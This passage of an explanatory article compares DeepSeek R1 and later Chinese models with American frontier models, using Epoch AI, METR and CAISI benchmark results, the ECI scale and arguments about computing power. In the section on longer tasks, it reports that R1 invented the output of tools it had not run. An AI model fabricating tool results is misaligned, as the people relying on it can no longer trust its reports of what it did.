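The low price fits Erdil's view that OpenAI had large margins on o1 but doesn't prove it, because a smaller model is normally cheaper to run. o3-mini also wasn't a full replacement for o1, since it could not process images and OpenAI still recommended o1 for broader general knowledge.

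## Did the results show that China was closing the gap with the United States?

R1 closed most of the gap between the best Chinese and American scores on both of Epoch AI's tests. It was still about four months behind OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1 that had reached roughly the same score on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Most later estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind. China has kept pace with rapid American progress, but the evidence that it is catching up is weak.

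### The market reaction and the BOND chart

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17%. Commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Epoch AI's tests can't have caused this reaction, because Epoch AI didn't announce its run of R1 until 7 February.

Epoch AI's results did feature in the later debate. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by a venture capital firm, includes a chart of Epoch AI's MATH Level 5 scores from June 2023 to April 2025. Its title contains the phrases "Gap Closing" and "China Rising", and a label gives R1 93% and o3-mini 95%. (Epoch AI's current figure for o3-mini is 96%.)

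The scores are right, but the chart groups models by whether people can download them, not by country. It is relevant to China only because the best downloadable model at the time was Chinese. The chart also uses the test on which R1 was closer to the leading model.

### How much of the gap R1 removed

Epoch AI made separate comparisons by openness and by country. When o1 came out, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data was Microsoft's Phi-4, which scored 20 points below o1 on GPQA Diamond and 29 below it on MATH Level 5. R1 reduced those gaps to about four and two points. Because Phi-4 is American, this change measures the progress of open-weight models, not of China.

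In its comparison by country, Epoch AI concluded that the best American models were still ahead on both tests, but that R1 had "reduced substantially" the gap with the rest of the world. Its data also includes earlier Chinese models, which allows a direct comparison between the two countries:

| Test | Date | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56% | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 43% | 13 |
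| GPQA Diamond | September 2024 | o1-preview, 70% | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 43% | 27 |
| GPQA Diamond | January 2025 | o1, 77% | R1, 72% | 4 to 5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 6 September 2024 | GPT-4o, 48% | DeepSeek-V2.5, 46% | 2 |
| MATH Level 5 | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, 81% | DeepSeek-V2.5, 46% | 35 |
| MATH Level 5 | 19 September 2024 | o1-mini, 81% | Qwen2.5-72B, 58% | 23 |
| MATH Level 5 | January 2025 | o3-mini, 95% | R1, 93% | 2 |

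The table probably exaggerates R1's contribution because Epoch AI's data for this comparison includes no Chinese model between September 2024 and R1. It leaves out DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December.

The mathematics scores don't show steady Chinese progress towards the American level. In early September 2024, DeepSeek was two points behind. Six days later OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and the gap grew to 35 points. R1 then brought it back to two. DeepSeek had learned to build a competitive reasoning model in about four months, which was impressive, but the gap was about the same as it had been in early September.

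SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes the same pattern in the gap between open and closed models. It divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). At the start of each era, one leading company jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and copy it. If that is right, the size of the gap depends heavily on when someone measures it, and January 2025 was a favorable time for DeepSeek.

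### Points and months

The gap can be measured in points, as the difference between two scores on the same date, or in months, as the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and Epoch AI measured it at 70% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days later and scored 69% or 72%, depending on the run, so it was about 4.3 months behind on this test. Erdil, who did not rely on Epoch AI's runs, estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind.

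A gap in points represents fewer months when scores are rising faster. The best American score on GPQA Diamond rose by 14 points in the 12 weeks before o1-preview came out. At that pace, even the 13-point gap of June 2024 amounted to only a few months of progress.

Gaps in points also shrink as a test approaches saturation, even if the models' abilities do not converge. On MATH Level 5, R1's two-point deficit sounds trivial, but R1 got 7% of the problems wrong and o1 only 5%, so R1 made 40% more mistakes. Another way to compare them is by the odds of a right answer:

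odds = share right ÷ share wrong

R1 scored 93% on MATH Level 5, so its odds of a correct answer were 93 ÷ 7, or 13.3. o1 scored 95%, which gives odds of 19, or 1.4 times as high. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 72% and o1 scored 77%, so o1's odds were 1.3 times as high. By this measure, the two-point gap in mathematics was slightly larger than the five-point gap in science. Some of the narrowing in BOND's chart was bound to happen once the leading models had almost no room left to improve.

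### R1 on longer tasks

R1 did less well on work that takes many steps. In March 2025, METR tested it on 76 tasks in areas such as software engineering, cyberattacks and AI research. The model had to plan, run commands and respond to the results. METR estimated that R1 had a 50% chance of completing a task that took a human expert 35 minutes. That was slightly better than o1-preview and much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR placed R1 at the level of the leading models of September 2024.

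DeepSeek-V3 scored 33 minutes on the same measure, so the reasoning training that had made R1 much better at mathematics had barely helped here. METR found this surprising because o1-preview was far ahead of GPT-4o.

R1 did even worse on six difficult AI research problems. It performed about as well as GPT-4o and well below o1, and it needed a 16-hour time limit to match what o1 achieved in one hour. METR saw R1 invent the output of tools it had not run, ignore formatting instructions and fail to recover from its own mistakes. These weaknesses would hardly matter on a test that asks for a single answer.

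METR had put only moderate effort into adapting its software to R1, and thought that some basic training for this kind of work might improve the model significantly. The results may therefore understate what R1 could have done.

In June 2025, METR published new estimates, based on a different set of tasks, of 27 minutes for R1, 22 for o1-preview and 39 for o1. The ranges are wide, at 14 to 51 minutes for R1 and 18 to 82 for o1, so the order of the models could be wrong. The May 2025 version of R1 reached 31 minutes. METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were similar to the leading models of late 2024, a lag of roughly half a year.

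### The gap on Epoch AI's combined scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces the dependence on any one test. It gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that they determine the model's score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−slope × (ability − difficulty)</sup>)

A test's difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI fits all these values at once to the scores it has collected, so models don't all need to have taken the same tests. The formula also accounts for saturation, because the curve flattens near 100%, where a small difference in score can represent a large difference in ability. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

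In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, R1 has an ECI of 139.3, between o1-preview at 135.3 and o1 at 142.3. R1 is slightly closer to o1, though the likely ranges for the two models overlap. Epoch AI's current model pages list R1 at 139 and o1 at 141, because the values shift as new results come in.

Using this scale, Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat the original GPT-4.

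Epoch AI does not name the model that set that minimum, but its published rule and scores suggest that R1 came close and probably did not set it. The rule treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. Judging by the GPT-4 example, it measures the gap from the release of the last leading American model that the Chinese one had matched. R1 had passed o1-preview but was three points short of o1, so its gap was again 4.3 months. By the same method, a reasoning model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series, released in July 2025, had a gap of 4.0 months. DeepSeek-V3's gap would be about 3.4 months, but Epoch AI lists one score for both the December 2024 version and a March 2025 update, which may overstate the original's performance.

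This way of counting also tends to overstate the lag. R1 was better than o1-preview, so American models must have passed its level between the releases of o1-preview and o1. R1 was therefore between one month and 4.3 months behind.

### The gap between open and closed models

Epoch AI uses the same scale to compare open-weight models with closed ones. In October 2025 it estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026 the gap was four months, or eight ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

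These figures are lower than the seven-month average for China, partly because they also include American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama series. The 2026 estimate also uses a lenient rule that treats an open model as caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the gap grows to six months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even that may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers put more effort into raising their public scores. The comparison also can include only models with enough public results, and American companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves.

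### US government tests of later Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several of R1's successors. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost all of them, with the widest margins in software engineering and cyber tasks. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

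That was a political reading of the results, and the comparison didn't test how close R1 had been at its release, because one of the American models, GPT-5, came out more than six months after R1. CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so a lag in ability had not stopped people from using them.

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from April 2026, about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested a lag of about two months. The table gives some of CAISI's scores:

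| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (contest mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software engineering) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek appeared to have caught up with Claude Opus 4.6 on science questions and contest mathematics, the two subjects Epoch AI used to test R1, but the other three tests suggest a clear American lead.

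CAISI's combined scale, which works much like the ECI, helps to explain this. Every 200 points on the scale triples the odds of solving a task, and GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12 times as high. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance, and if V4 Pro has a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 99% chance. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the harder problem and nine on the easier one.

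CAISI has an interest in the outcome, since its work is meant to support American leadership in AI. It also built two of the tests on which V4 Pro did badly, and has not made PortBench public. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score. The match suggests that DeepSeek reported the score honestly, as Epoch AI's run had suggested for R1, but CAISI still found an eight-month gap overall.

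CAISI reached similar conclusions about other Chinese companies' models. In November 2025, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet, but still behind the leading American models. In July 2026, it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had probably been the best open-weight model when it was released, but was also behind them.

### The newest estimates

Kimi K3 prompted the same argument as R1 when Moonshot announced it in July 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that K3 rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models on key benchmarks, and described this as a sign of how quickly an American lead could shrink.

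*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), showed how much the answer depends on the choice of tests. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an Artificial Analysis index that gives 58% of its weight to agent and coding tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of its ECI. Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks included no serious mathematics tests, and Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems.

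All these figures measure how long ago American models were at the Chinese models' present level. scaling01 also extended the Chinese trend to estimate when China would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026. The estimate was March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. Forecasts like this are much less certain because they assume that the trend will continue.

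The gap also varies by subject. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model in this area, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models. A September report put the lag at about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

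### Why the gap has lasted

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho attributes China's lag mainly to having less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Its speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as many.

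Chinese companies can make up part of the difference by copying ideas, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, or by training on the output of stronger models. Ho thinks training on that output could reduce the computation they need severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Its benefits may also be narrow. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's output, the savings in computation were far larger on MATH than on GPQA Diamond, so a high score on one test could overstate a model's general ability.

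Ho tentatively suggests that the lag has stayed fairly constant because the ratio between American and Chinese computing power has not changed much. He doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips and its own production will take time to grow. He is much less certain about the longer term.
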